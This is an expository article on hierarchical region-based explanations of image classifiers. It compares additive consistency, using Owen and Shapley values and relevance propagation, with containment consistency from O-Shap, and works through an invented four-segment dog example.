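# Consistency between parent and child regions in hierarchical explanations of image classifiers

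## How an image is split into nested regions and each region is scored

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "dog", "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks with millions of parameters, and reading those parameters does not reveal why a particular photograph got a high score for "dog". Explanation methods are meant to show why, usually by marking the parts of the picture that raised or lowered the score. A hierarchical explanation divides the image into large regions, divides those into smaller ones, and gives every region, from the whole picture down to the smallest piece, a number for how much it matters to the decision.

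Because the small regions lie inside the large ones, their scores should be related. If a dog's face strongly supports "dog", we expect the region around the face to support it too, though it is less clear how much, or whether it must. Researchers disagree about this, so they differ in how they draw regions, compute scores and define errors.

### Regions instead of pixels

Many explanation methods give a score to each pixel. Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting auto-encoders and segmentation methods for middle-level explanations of image classification systems*, object that viewers must then work out which object or part the scattered highlighted pixels represent. A region-based explanation instead scores sets of pixels that ideally correspond to something a person could name, such as an ear or a wheel.

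The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which dates from 2016. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) describes it in three steps. First, a segmentation algorithm partitions the image into regions, often called superpixels, so that every pixel belongs to exactly one. LIME then makes many copies of the image, each with a random selection of regions left visible and the others covered by a flat colour, and runs the classifier on each copy. Finally, it fits a simple model, normally a linear one, that predicts the classifier's output from which regions are visible. Each region's score is its coefficient in that model. LIME doesn't need access to the inside of the network, but it depends on the initial segmentation because only those regions can receive a score.

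### Why one scale is not enough

A flat segmentation fixes the size of the regions before anyone knows where the evidence lies. Telnoff and colleagues show the problem this can cause, using a classifier that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices, budgets and forms. Earlier work had found that classifiers trained on this benchmark rely on small identification codes printed on the page, which have little to do with whether a document is an invoice. With a segmentation built from the boxes around pieces of text, the code was the most important region in 15 of 60 test images. The researchers then explained the same 15 documents with SLIC, a standard algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. SLIC merged the code with the blank paper around it, and the code reached the top five regions in only 5 documents. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39 and its worst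 was 71.

Telnoff and colleagues selected those 15 documents because the code had already been detected using text boxes, so the count does not measure how often superpixels would expose something that text boxes miss. It does show that a decisive detail can go undetected when its region is too large.

Splitting an image into finer regions can make the region rankings less consistent between runs. In the same study, the researchers repeated each explanation with new random masks and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical. With text boxes plus a 4×4 grid over the rest of the page, agreement was 0.84. It fell to 0.76 with a 10×10 grid and to 0.62 with a 30×10 grid. More regions mean more coefficients to estimate from the same number of altered copies. Extra copies help, but each one requires another run of the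 classifier.

On very large images, this requires a prohibitive number of model runs. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) calculates that a method that covers one square patch at a time needs 1 + (L/w)² runs, where L is the side of the image and w the side of the patch. With 16-pixel patches on an image 8,192 pixels wide, one explanation takes 262,145 runs. Larger patches need fewer runs but can hide small features. A 16×16 grid laid along the 110,848-pixel side of one of the paper's microscope slides has cells almost 7,000 pixels long, so a small tumour can easily be missed.

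Region size also affects how easily a person can read an explanation. Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2024), in *Reasoning with trees*, observe that small regions can be hard to interpret and large ones may miss fine detail. *LIMEcraft* (2021) adds that some content needs much larger superpixels than other content in the same image, and that automatic segmentation sometimes puts different objects into the same superpixel. A method with a single fixed partition cannot correct these problems. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, point out that if the segmentation is inaccurate, the explanation is poor, and LIME has no opportunity to refine it.

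### Region trees

A region tree represents an image at many scales at once by dividing it into nested regions. The whole image is the root, the smallest segments are the leaves, and each parent is the union of its children. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a car. The first level separates the car from the background, the second divides the car into three parts, and the third goes down to single pixels.

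Apicella and colleagues state two conditions for a stack of segmentations at different scales to form such a tree. A contour that exists at a coarse scale must also exist at every finer scale, and contours must not move as the number of regions falls. Together, these conditions guarantee that every coarse region is a union of finer ones.

A tree of regions can be built by starting with the full rectangle and repeatedly cutting it in half, or by starting with pixels and repeatedly merging neighbours that look alike. *Beyond Pixels* (2024) takes its segments from Segment Anything, a large network that outlines objects in almost any picture, and arranges them into a hierarchy for LIME. A tree that starts from n pixels and merges two regions at a time needs n − 1 merges and ends up with 2n − 1 regions, which is 100,351 for an image of 224×224 pixels. People rarely want a score for every region.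 Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues ignore regions below a minimum size (500 pixels in one of their set-ups), and other methods start near the root and examine the parts of only those regions that look promising.

Apicella and colleagues give an example of what the extra levels can offer. VGG16, a widely used image network, had labelled a dog as a poodle although it was plainly another breed. Their method picks the most relevant region at the coarsest level, then the most relevant piece inside that region, and so on through three levels. After inspecting these regions, the researchers concluded that the wig on the dog's head had caused the error. They judged this by eye, so the example is more an illustration than a test. The method also descends only into regions that already scored well, so it assumes that a decisive detail will give the larger region around it a high score.

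### Masked scores and attributions

Scoring a region requires knowing how the classifier behaves when part of the image is missing. Most classifiers cannot accept an image with holes in it, so an explanation method has to replace the removed pixels with a filler value, and the choice of filler can change the scores. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) analyse 26 removal-based explanation methods, whose fillers include zeros, uniform grey, a blurred copy of the image, content from a generative model, and an average over values drawn from other data. They do not regard all of these as genuine removal, since blurring, for instance, leaves large shapes such as mountains recognisable. Telnoff and colleagues use black, Zhou and colleagues use a mean value, and Danese and colleagues replace each pixel with the average of its block in a coarse grid.

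For a given filler and a set of regions S, the masked score v(S) is the classifier's score for the class in question when only the pixels in S remain and filler replaces the rest. By convention, one subtracts the score of the completely masked image from every value, so that v of the empty set is 0. v(S) is then the amount that the visible pixels add to the score of an image of pure filler, and a negative value means that they lower the score.

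Turning a score into a yes-or-no decision requires a threshold. Zhou and colleagues call a region positive for a class when its score, computed with the rest of the image masked, is at least some threshold τ. Subtracting the same constant from every score and from τ doesn't change any decision.

An attribution, unlike a masked score, is the number that an explanation method assigns to a region as its share of the classifier's score. Covert and colleagues relate the two by treating an attribution method as a rule for summarizing masked scores. The masked scores of all possible combinations of n regions form a table with 2ⁿ entries, far too many to present, and the rule condenses that table into one number per region. Different rules give different numbers for the same classifier, image and filler.

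The simplest rule keeps only region i, so its attribution is its masked score, v({i}). Another rule deletes only region i, and the attribution is the resulting drop in score, v(N) − v(N∖{i}), where N is the set of all regions. Danese and colleagues use this drop to guide their search, and Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues offer it as one way to score the regions of their tree. Both rules need only about one run of the classifier per region, but each tests the region in a single context, either alone or with all the other regions present.

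The third approach averages over contexts. LIME does so in its own way by fitting a model to random masks. The rule with the strongest theoretical standing is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way of dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. Imagine adding the regions to an empty image one at a time and noting how much the score changes when region i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all possible orders. In the form that Covert and colleagues give,

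φᵢ = Σ 1/(n·C(n−1, |S|)) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of regions that does not contain i, |S| is the number of regions in S, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of ways to choose that many from the other n − 1. Each possible size of S receives a total weight of 1/n, which the sets of that size share equally. (Zhou and colleagues print the coefficient without inverting it, evidently a slip, since with four regions the weights would then add up to 5 instead of 1.)

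Shapley values have a combination of properties that other rules lack. They add up to the score of the whole image, interchangeable regions receive equal values, and a region that never changes the score receives zero. An exact calculation for n regions needs all 2ⁿ masked scores, which is about 10¹⁵ for 50 regions. In practice, researchers therefore draw random samples or use a shortcut such as the Owen value, a variant for grouped regions in which each group other than the region's own is either included whole or left out.

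The two kinds of score are easy to confuse. In a single method, Zhou and colleagues use the keep-only score to determine whether a region is positive and the Owen value to produce the heatmap that the user sees, but they also call the keep-only score an "attribution score". An attribution can also depend on where a region sits in a hierarchy. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues let small segments inherit importance from the larger ones above them, so in a photograph of a dog with its owner, the dog's eyes are rated more important than the owner's.

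### Four segments and two trees

A small invented case makes the differences visible. An image consists of four segments: a dog's face (1), the dog's body (2), some grass (3) and a cat (4). The class is "dog" and the threshold is 0.5. The classifier follows three rules:

- The score is 0.8 if the face or the body is present, and having both adds nothing further.
- It rises by 0.3 if face, body and grass are all present.
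- It falls by 0.4 if the cat is present.

The scores are on the classifier's raw scale, not probabilities, so they can exceed 1 or drop below 0.

Two trees with the same root and the same four leaves divide this image. The object tree first separates the dog {1,2} from its surroundings {3,4}. The grid tree cuts the image down the middle regardless of content, which groups the dog's face with the cat {1,4} and the dog's body with the grass {2,3}.

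| Region | Content | Masked score | Positive at 0.5? | Drop when deleted | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog's face | 0.8 | yes | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | dog's body | 0.8 | yes | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | grass | 0 | no | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | cat | −0.4 | no | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| {1,2} | dog (object tree) | 0.8 | yes | 1.1 | – |
| {3,4} | grass and cat (object tree) | −0.4 | no | −0.1 | – |
| {1,4} | face and cat (grid tree) | 0.4 | no | −0.1 | – |
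| {2,3} | body and grass (grid tree) | 0.8 | yes | 0.3 | – |
| {1,2,3,4} | whole image | 0.7 | yes | 0.7 | – |

The three scoring methods produce the same score for the cat but differ on most other regions. Deleting the dog's face lowers the classifier's output by only 0.3, because the body is still enough for the 0.8 and only the bonus for a complete dog on grass is lost. Deleting the grass also lowers the output by 0.3, so the grass and the face have equal deletion scores, even though the keep-only score for the grass is zero. Danese and colleagues warn that their own deletion score has the same weakness, because redundant evidence or an interaction between distant regions can make a region look unimportant when its contents do contribute.

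The Shapley values lie in between. In half of all orders, the face comes before the body and adds 0.8. In a third, it comes after both the body and the grass and adds 0.3. In the remaining sixth, it adds nothing. The face's Shapley value is the average, 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The grass adds 0.3 only when it comes after both parts of the dog, which also happens in a third of the orders, so its value is 0.1. The four values sum to 0.7, the score of the whole image.

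In the lower half of the table, parents' scores differ from what their children's scores would suggest. The whole dog scores 0.8, the same as its face or its body alone. The face is positive by itself, but the region {1,4} that contains it scores 0.4 and is not. These are undisputed facts about the classifier. The dispute is over what number an explanation should give a parent (hence the dashes in the last column) and whether a tree containing a region like {1,4} is faulty.

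Under additive consistency, a parent's attribution must equal the sum of its children's attributions. Under containment consistency, which Zhou and colleagues call the positive T-property, a parent must be positive for a class whenever any of its children is. A third option is to impose neither requirement and let a parent's score differ from its children's, on the grounds that the difference is informative about interaction, the part of the score that depends on several regions jointly.

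## The view that a parent's score should equal the sum of its children's

Supporters of additive consistency hold that an explanation should divide the classifier's score for the whole image among the large regions, then divide each region's share among its parts, and so on down to the leaves. This way, none of the score is lost or counted twice. For example, if the region containing a dog is divided into face and body, the scores for the face and body add up to the score for the dog.

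Under the two scoring rules that need little compute, the children's scores don't add up to the parent's. In the invented image with a dog, some grass and a cat, the dog's face and body each have a keep-only score of 0.8. These sum to 1.6, but the whole dog scores only 0.8, because the sum counts the evidence shared by the face and body twice. Deletion scores miss some of this shared evidence. Removing either the face or the body lowers the classifier's score by 0.3, but removing both lowers it by 1.1, so 0.5 of the dog's effect appears in neither part's score.

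Shapley values add up to the score of the whole image, so one could compute them for the leaves and give each parent the sum. That would satisfy additive consistency, but a parent's score could then depend on whether it was split. If the dog is split into face and body, each has a Shapley value of 0.5, which gives the dog 1.0. If the image has just two regions, the dog and its surroundings, the dog adds 0.8 when it comes first and 1.1 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.95. A rule that game theorists designed for negotiations between groups removes this discrepancy.

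### Owen's value for grouped players

In game theory the segments are players, and v(S) is what the players in S earn by working together. Guillermo Owen extended the Shapley value in 1977 to games with "a priori unions", in which the players have formed groups before the negotiation starts. He, Shan and Zhou (2025) explain in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* that common interests often lead some players to prefer working with each other. Like the Shapley value, Owen's rule averages over orders of arrival, but only those in which the members of each union arrive consecutively. The segments that arrive before segment i are therefore some complete unions and perhaps some members of i's own union.

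For a segment i in a union of t segments, with m unions in all, the Owen value is

Owᵢ = Σ_H Σ_S 1/(m·C(m−1, |H|)) · 1/(t·C(t−1, |S|)) · [v(Q_H ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(Q_H ∪ S)].

H runs over all subsets of the other unions, Q_H contains every segment in the selected unions, and S runs over all subsets of the other members of i's union. The two fractions are ordinary Shapley weights, one for the unions and one for the members inside a union. Rashid and colleagues print the formula this way, but Zhou and colleagues again do not invert the binomial coefficients.

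The grouping greatly reduces computation. Rashid and colleagues give the example of six segments grouped into the unions {1,2}, {3,4,5} and {6}. Computing a flat Shapley value for segment 1 requires measuring its contribution in 32 contexts. The Owen value requires only 8, because segments 3, 4 and 5 are either all present or all absent.

Owen proved that only one rule satisfies five axioms, which He and colleagues list. Two are familiar from the Shapley value: the values add up to the score of the whole image (efficiency), and a segment that never changes the score gets zero (the null-player axiom). The other three translate to images as follows:

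- **Additivity.** If a classifier's score is the sum of two other scores, each segment's value is the sum of its values for those two. (This is about adding classifiers, so it is a different requirement from additive consistency.)
- **Symmetry within unions.** Two segments of the same union that always contribute equally get equal values.
- **Symmetry between unions.** Two unions that always contribute equally when they join as wholes get equal totals.

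Symmetry between unions applies regardless of how many members each union has. In an example from He and colleagues, an industry has a union of manufacturers and a union of sales channels, and neither can earn anything without the other. Each union receives half of the joint profit, however many firms belong to it. Similarly, a large image region and a tiny one split their joint effect equally if neither has any effect alone.

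Zhou and colleagues base their method on the Owen value but use different axioms. They leave out symmetry between unions and replace the null-player axiom with "group dummy", which requires every segment in a group to get zero if the group as a whole never changes the score. The Owen value does not satisfy this axiom. For example, if one segment in a group of two always raises the score by 1 and the other always lowers it by 1, the group as a whole never changes the score. The segments' Owen values are +1 and −1, so the group's total is zero but neither segment's value is.

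They changed the axiom because, they argued, redundant neighbouring pixels would otherwise all get zero. But the null-player axiom applies only to a segment that changes nothing in any context. The dog's face adds nothing once the body is visible, yet its Shapley value is still 0.5. This mistake weakens their justification for the Owen value but doesn't make the value itself any worse.

The most important property for hierarchical explanations follows from the Owen formula. The quotient game is a smaller game in which each union is a single player, with a value given by the ordinary Shapley formula. Under the quotient game property, a union's value in this game equals the sum of its members' values in the full game. *New results on egalitarian values for games with a priori unions* (2024) points out that the Owen value has this property and that the Banzhaf–Owen value, a related rule that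 gives every combination equal weight, lacks it. With Owen values, the dog is worth 0.95 whether or not it is divided into parts, and its parts' values sum to 0.95.

### From two levels to a whole tree

Owen suggested that unions could contain smaller groups. Besner (2018), in *Weighted Shapley hierarchy levels values*, quotes Owen's example of union members who belong to the same clan and act together against the rest of the union. Winter (1989), in *A Value for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation*, developed this suggestion into a general model with a sequence of partitions, each finer than the one above it. The layers of a region tree form such a sequence.

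Besner's method divides the score from the top down. First, ordinary Shapley values split the score of the whole image among the largest regions. In the example, with the tree that separates the dog from its surroundings, 0.7 splits into 0.95 for the dog and −0.25 for the rest. The next step splits the dog's 0.95 between its face and body. If only the face or only the body took the dog's place in the upper game, it would earn 0.8, while both together earn 0.95. The Shapley values of this smaller game are 0.475 each. With a deeper tree, this step repeats at every level.

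Besner also gives a formula that amounts to splitting joint effects level by level. It divides whatever a set of segments adds, beyond what its smaller subsets provide, equally among the top-level regions that the set touches. It then divides each region's share equally among the sub-regions that the set touches, and so on. Winter's rule therefore gives half of the 0.3 bonus for a complete dog on grass to the dog and half to the surroundings, so the dog gets 0.15. Flat Shapley values give 0.1 to each of the three segments, so the dog gets 0.2. This difference accounts for the whole gap between 1.0 and 0.95.

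Besner uses the term "level game property" for the many-level version of the quotient game property. It requires that, at every level, the values inside a region add up to what the region would receive if the regions of that level were the players.

Most image methods use binary trees, and for these the calculation reduces to a short recursion. In Owen's two-level formula, the inner sum over S is just the Shapley value of segment i inside its union, computed while the other unions in Q_H stay visible. If the union itself contains groups, we can replace that inner Shapley value with another Owen value, and continue down to the leaves. In a binary tree each region has one sibling, so the outer sum has only two terms, one with the sibling hidden and one with it visible. With m = 2, both weights equal ½. For a pixel i that belongs to the child T₁ of a region T, Rashid and colleagues arrive at

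Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q ∪ T₂, T₁) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q, T₁) if T splits into T₁ and T₂,

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = [v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q)] / |T| if T does not split further.

Q is the set of pixels that stay visible throughout, and |T| is the number of pixels in T. The calculation starts at the root with Q empty. An undivided region spreads its contribution evenly over its pixels. Rashid and colleagues say they did not find this recursion in the published literature. The Partition Explainer in SHAP, a software package that many people use for Shapley-based explanations, already does an equivalent calculation. It uses an axis-aligned tree, made by repeatedly halving rectangles, while ShapBPT builds a binary partition tree by merging pixels according to colour and shape.

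For the dog's face in the object tree, the recursion produces four contexts with equal weight. The face adds 0.8 to an empty image, 0 when the body is visible, 0.8 when the grass and the cat are visible, and 0.3 when everything else is visible. The average is 0.475, which is also the result of Besner's top-down procedure.

Additive consistency holds in every context separately. When T splits while Q is visible, the two children receive

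T₁: ½[v(Q ∪ T₁) − v(Q)] + ½[v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q ∪ T₂)]

T₂: ½[v(Q ∪ T₂) − v(Q)] + ½[v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q ∪ T₁)]

The terms with only one child visible cancel in the sum, leaving v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q), which is the parent's contribution in the same context.

The cost grows quickly with depth. Splitting a region in one context takes two new runs of the classifier, one for each child. It also creates four cases at the next level, because each child occurs with its sibling hidden and with its sibling visible. For a balanced tree of depth d, the number of runs is a(d) = 4a(d−1) + 2 with a(0) = 0, which gives a(d) = ⅔(4ᵈ − 1). (Rashid and colleagues print d − 1 as the exponent, which would make the first split free, but their conclusion that the cost is of order 4ᵈ is right.)

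A balanced binary tree with n leaves has depth log₂ n, so a complete calculation takes about ⅔n² runs. The complexity analysis by Zhou and colleagues also gives n² for a binary hierarchy. For 64 regions, the recursion needs 2,730 runs, compared with about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for exact flat Shapley values. Splitting a 224×224 image down to single pixels would still take about 1.7 billion runs. The largest budget in ShapBPT's tests is 1,000 runs, enough for five complete levels, or 32 regions. ShapBPT therefore splits only the branches that look most promising.

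### The same image under two trees

The table shows the recursion's results for both trees in the example. The flat column lists ordinary Shapley values for the segments and sums of those values for the larger regions.

| Region | Content | Flat Shapley | Object tree | Grid tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog's face | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.55 |
| 2 | dog's body | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 3 | grass | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
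| 4 | cat | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| {1,2} | dog | 1.0 | 0.95 | – |
| {3,4} | grass and cat | −0.3 | −0.25 | – |
| {1,4} | face and cat | 0.1 | – | 0.15 |
| {2,3} | body and grass | 0.6 | – | 0.55 |
| {1,2,3,4} | whole image | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The scores in all three columns add up. The object tree divides 0.7 into 0.95 and −0.25, the grid tree divides it into 0.15 and 0.55, and in both trees the segments' scores sum exactly to their parents' scores. They must, because the terms in the recursion cancel regardless of what the regions contain. Checking the sums therefore cannot reveal that the grid tree has grouped a dog's face with a cat.

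The requirement that scores add up is very weak on its own. *On egalitarian values for cooperative games with level structures* (2024) includes a rule that divides the total equally among the components at each level. Applied to the object tree, it would give 0.35 each to the dog and its surroundings, and then 0.175 to every segment, including the cat. The totals agree at every level even though the rule uses no masked score except that of the whole image. Besner's weighted values also add up for any positive weights on the regions, but they can give a non-zero value to a segment that never affects the score. The Owen value is more credible than these alternatives because of its other axioms.

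One of those axioms, equal treatment, also weakens when the tree is poor. The dog's face and body contribute the same amount to the classifier's score in every context, and both flat Shapley values and the object tree give them equal values. The grid tree gives the face 0.55 and the body 0.475, which the Owen value permits because it guarantees equal treatment only for segments in the same union. The grid tree groups the body with the grass, so its calculation never adds the face to an image that shows the body without the grass, the only situation in which the face would add nothing. The calculation uses 12 of the 16 possible masked scores, but not the score for the dog by itself.

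A supporter of the Owen value can reply that the grouping is part of the question. Someone who asks how the score divides between "face and cat" and "body and grass" should expect a different answer from someone who asks about the dog and its surroundings. The reply is reasonable when the reader chose the groups or would recognise them, but much less convincing when a program cut the image in half for convenience.

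Rashid and colleagues treat the Owen value as an approximation to the flat Shapley value, and call it the Shapley value for short. On this view, a good tree keeps the approximation close. They expect trees that follow colour and shape to do this, because parts of an image that look alike probably have similar Shapley values. The example doesn't support this expectation, since the object tree's four segment values differ from the flat ones by a total of 0.10, and so do the grid tree's. Four invented segments can't show what happens in real photographs, but they do show that a tree can follow the object perfectly and be no closer to the flat values than a grid tree.

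Cancellation causes a more practical problem. The face has the highest value of any segment in the grid tree, at 0.55, but it shares a parent with the cat, so the parent gets only 0.15. The other half of the image, which has weaker evidence for the dog and none against it, gets 0.55. A reader who starts with the large regions would look for the strongest evidence in the wrong half.

If the budget runs out before the method splits the region with the face and the cat, the recursion spreads the region's 0.15 evenly over its pixels. If the face and the cat are the same size, each gets 0.075. The sums are still correct, but the heatmap shows the cat as weak evidence for "dog" when it is the only thing in the image that counts against that label.

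### Relevance propagation

Another family of methods obtains additive regions without masking anything. Layer-wise relevance propagation, from 2015, starts with the classifier's output score and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit divides the relevance it has received among the units that fed it, until all of it has reached the pixels or the network's bias terms, which are constants that the network adds to its internal sums. A common version, the z⁺ rule, divides in proportion to the positive contributions:

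μ_u = Σ_v (z⁺_uv / Σ_r z⁺_rv) · μ_v,

where μ is a unit's relevance and z⁺_uv is the contribution of unit u to unit v, counted as zero if negative. The relevance of a region is simply the sum over its pixels.

The method avoids one weakness of the Owen value because it computes the pixel values before anyone draws a region, so a face has the same relevance whether its parent region is a dog or a rectangle. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, prove that relevance also adds up inside the network. For any division of the input into regions, each hidden unit's relevance can be split into the amounts that end in each region, and these amounts add up both by unit and by region.

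They tested this on VGG-16 with 200 photographs of cats and dogs, using existing annotations to separate the head, the body and the background. The identity held to within 8 parts in 10 million of the output score on every photograph. The medians under the z⁺ rule were:

| Part | Share of image area | Share of score |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 21% | 42% |
| Body | 26% | 22% |
| Background | 49% | 18% |
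| Bias terms | – | 17% |

Per unit of area, the head received more relevance than the body in 198 of the 200 photographs. The researchers examined 581 photographs to find these 200, excluding those where the crop cut off the head or where the head or body was too small. The result therefore applies to animals that are mostly in view. Because of the bias terms, the image regions together account for only about five-sixths of the score, so additivity holds only if the sum includes a term that belongs to no region.

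Each part's share also depends on the rule. A variant in which more active units pass more relevance to their positive inputs lowered the share of the bias terms from 17% to 9% and raised that of the background from 18% to 23%, though the shares still added up to the total.

Gibaru and Nyiri compared six rules on VGG-16. All six conserved the output score almost exactly, but the resulting maps had little else in common. To test the maps, they blurred square patches of 200 photographs, starting once with the most relevant patch and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two score curves. A useful map should produce a large area. The area was 0.431 for the z⁺ rule, 0.053 for LRP₀, which keeps all contributions with their signs, and −0.001 for a random map. Half of the relevance in the LRP₀ maps was negative, with signs that alternated from pixel to pixel, so the values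 largely cancelled within each patch. The bias terms retained 92% of the score. This is the grid tree's cancellation problem in a real network, and it makes the region totals nearly useless.

The paper's new rule, Sinkhorn relevance propagation, searches for the conserved flow that is closest overall to the network's forward activations, whereas the z⁺ rule divides relevance one unit at a time. In the same blurring test, it reached 0.329 and took 22 seconds per image, compared with 0.16 seconds for the z⁺ rule. Its results also depend on details of the network that don't affect the classifier's behaviour. In a toy network with an output of 5, the rule sends 10/3 of relevance through one of the two hidden units. Multiplying that unit's activity by nine and dividing its outgoing weight by nine leaves the output unchanged for every input, but raises the relevance sent through the unit to 30/7.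 Shapley and Owen values cannot change in this way because they use only the classifier's outputs.

Rules that produce no negative relevance, such as z⁺, also prevent cancellation. A parent is then always at least as relevant as each of its children, so if a region is above some threshold, every region containing it is too. But these rules cannot identify anything in the image as evidence against a class, so they could never give the cat in the example a negative value for "dog". Gibaru and Nyiri also found that every rule they tested except LRP₀ ranked the pixels almost identically for the predicted class and the runner-up, with a rank correlation of 1.00 after rounding. A region's total under these rules therefore does little to explain why the classifier preferred one class to the other.

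Relevance also has no fixed relation to masked scores. Gibaru and Nyiri explain that relevance propagation describes how the output is shared among the inputs and does not predict how the output would change if the inputs changed. If the head has 42% of the relevance, VGG-16 might or might not recognise the dog with everything else hidden. Finding out requires running the classifier on that masked image.

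## The view that a region containing a positive region must be positive

Containment consistency requires a region to be positive for a class whenever some region inside it is positive. Whether this holds depends on how the classifier scores partly masked images, so no attribution rule can guarantee it. The grid tree in the invented example meets the additive requirement but fails this one, because the dog's face is positive and the region that joins it to the cat is not.

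Zhou and colleagues consider such a tree defective. In February 2026 they made containment a condition for a valid hierarchy of regions and proposed O-Shap, a method designed to satisfy it. They took the condition from research on class labels, where it is hard to dispute.

### From genes to pixels

Bi and Kwok (2011), in *Multi-Label Classification on Tree- and DAG-Structured Hierarchies*, studied items that can have several labels, such as genes with several functions. Catalogues of gene functions run from general to specific, and a gene with a specific function also has every more general function above it. A program that predicts each label separately may assign a gene the specific function but not the general one, which makes the result hard to interpret. Bi and Kwok call the labels in a tree consistent if they have the T-property, which means that whenever a label is positive, its parent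 is positive too.

Their method enforces this property. Given a score for every label and the number of labels to assign, it looks for the highest-scoring set that has the T-property. Suppose a specific function scores 0.9 and its parent scores 0.2. The method cannot choose the specific function alone, so it merges the two into a "supernode" with their average score, 0.55, and then compares that score with those of the other labels.

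Li, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hierarchical Semantic Segmentation*, applied the idea to networks that assign classes to every pixel of a photograph. A pixel on a cyclist belongs to "bicyclist", "rider" and "human", each more general than the last. For the labels of a single pixel, they define two properties:

- **Positive T-property.** If a class is positive, all classes above it are positive.
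- **Negative T-property.** If a class is negative, the classes directly below it are negative.

They describe the two properties as complementary and point out that earlier work had ignored the second. For yes-or-no labels, however, the two are the same requirement, because "if the child is positive, the parent is positive" and "if the parent is negative, the child is negative" are contrapositives. Both exclude only a positive child with a negative parent. The first definition covers all ancestors and the second only direct children, but applying the second one level at a time covers all descendants.

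### Child score ≤ parent score

Li and colleagues also turn each property into a constraint on scores between 0 and 1. If class v is positive and u is above it, the constraint is s_v ≤ s_u. If v is negative and u is directly below it, the constraint is 1 − s_v ≤ 1 − s_u, which rearranges to s_u ≤ s_v. In both cases, the child's score must not exceed the parent's.

This inequality is stronger than the T-property at one threshold, because it holds exactly when the T-property holds at every threshold. If the child's score is no higher than the parent's, the parent reaches every threshold that the child reaches. If the child's score is higher, a threshold equal to the child's score makes the child positive and the parent negative.

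The two constraints still have different effects in training, because the positive constraint applies to pairs of classes in which the child is truly positive, and the negative constraint applies to pairs in which the parent is truly negative. The training rule replaces the score of each correct class with the lowest score among that class and the classes above it. If a network gives a pixel on a cyclist scores of 0.9 for "human", 0.4 for "rider" and 0.8 for "bicyclist", the score for "bicyclist" becomes 0.4, so the penalty includes the mistake about "rider" twice. For an incorrect class, the rule uses the highest score among that class and the classes below it.

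This training rule produced a higher average overlap between predicted and true areas for the finest classes than a standard one that treats each class separately. The overlap rose from 37.3% to 38.7% on a collection of street scenes and from 67.4% to 72.2% on a collection of human bodies. One would expect some improvement, since the correct labels of a pixel always obey the rule.

### An earlier rule for regions

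Zhou and colleagues cite two papers, by Bi and Kwok and by Li and colleagues, as sources for an established definition, but neither compares a region with a larger region around it. *Deep Hierarchical Parsing for Semantic Segmentation* (Sharma, Tuzel and Jacobs, 2015), which they do not cite, comes closer to their version. Its method divides a photograph into superpixels and merges random pairs of neighbouring regions until one region covers the whole image. Each region has a list of classes, and a parent's list must include every class on its children's lists. Any labelling that breaks this rule receives an infinite penalty, so the method never selects it.

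The rule works on any tree because a class belongs on a region's list if at least one superpixel of that class lies in the region. A region with a dog's face and a cat in it has both labels, and adding more of the cat cannot remove "dog". The merging is random, and about 35% of the merged regions contain more than one category, but the correct labels still satisfy the rule everywhere. If Sharma and colleagues had labelled the invented image, the grid tree would have been as consistent as the object tree.

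The rule contributed little to accuracy. On one set of outdoor photographs, adding the part of the system that contains the rule raised the average overlap from 64.0% to 64.5%, which Sharma and colleagues call a marginal improvement.

### The argument for containment

In O-Shap's version, the class stays the same and the region grows. Zhou and colleagues argue that if a classifier labels a segment "dog" because it contains a dog's face, its decision on a larger segment with the same face must not contradict that label.

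The view is appealing because a larger region still shows every pixel that supported the first decision. A person who has recognised a dog does not stop recognising it when someone uncovers the lawn around it. Violations also make an explanation hard to interpret. If the face is classified as "dog" but the left half of the picture, which includes the face, is not, the reader cannot tell whether the classifier is behaving strangely or the method has drawn its regions badly.

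Some classifiers would satisfy the requirement on every tree. For example, a classifier might rate how much each fully visible patch of the image looks like a dog's face and return the highest rating. Uncovering more pixels adds patches without removing any, so the highest rating cannot fall. In general, containment holds for every tree and every threshold exactly when the masked score is monotone, meaning that v(S) ≤ v(T) whenever S lies inside T. Otherwise, some region S scores higher than a region T that contains it, and any tree with S as a child of T violates containment at the threshold τ = v(S).

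Whether containment holds on every tree therefore depends only on the classifier. A segmentation can at most avoid enlarging regions in ways that lower the score.

### Why the rule is weaker for regions

In a label tree, the rule follows from the meanings of the labels. Every bed is a piece of furniture, so if a program labels a picture both "bed" and "not furniture", at least one label is wrong, whatever the picture shows.

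Classifiers do make such mistakes. In *Visually Consistent Hierarchical Image Classification*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP, a general-purpose model that matches images with text, on photographs that each have one coarse and one fine label. On one collection, CLIP got both labels right for only about half of the images. It gave one image the coarse label "equipment" and the fine label "miniskirt". They measure inconsistency as the share of images whose predicted labels do not lie on one path through the label tree. This doesn't require the correct labels, because when two predicted labels conflict, at least one must be wrong.

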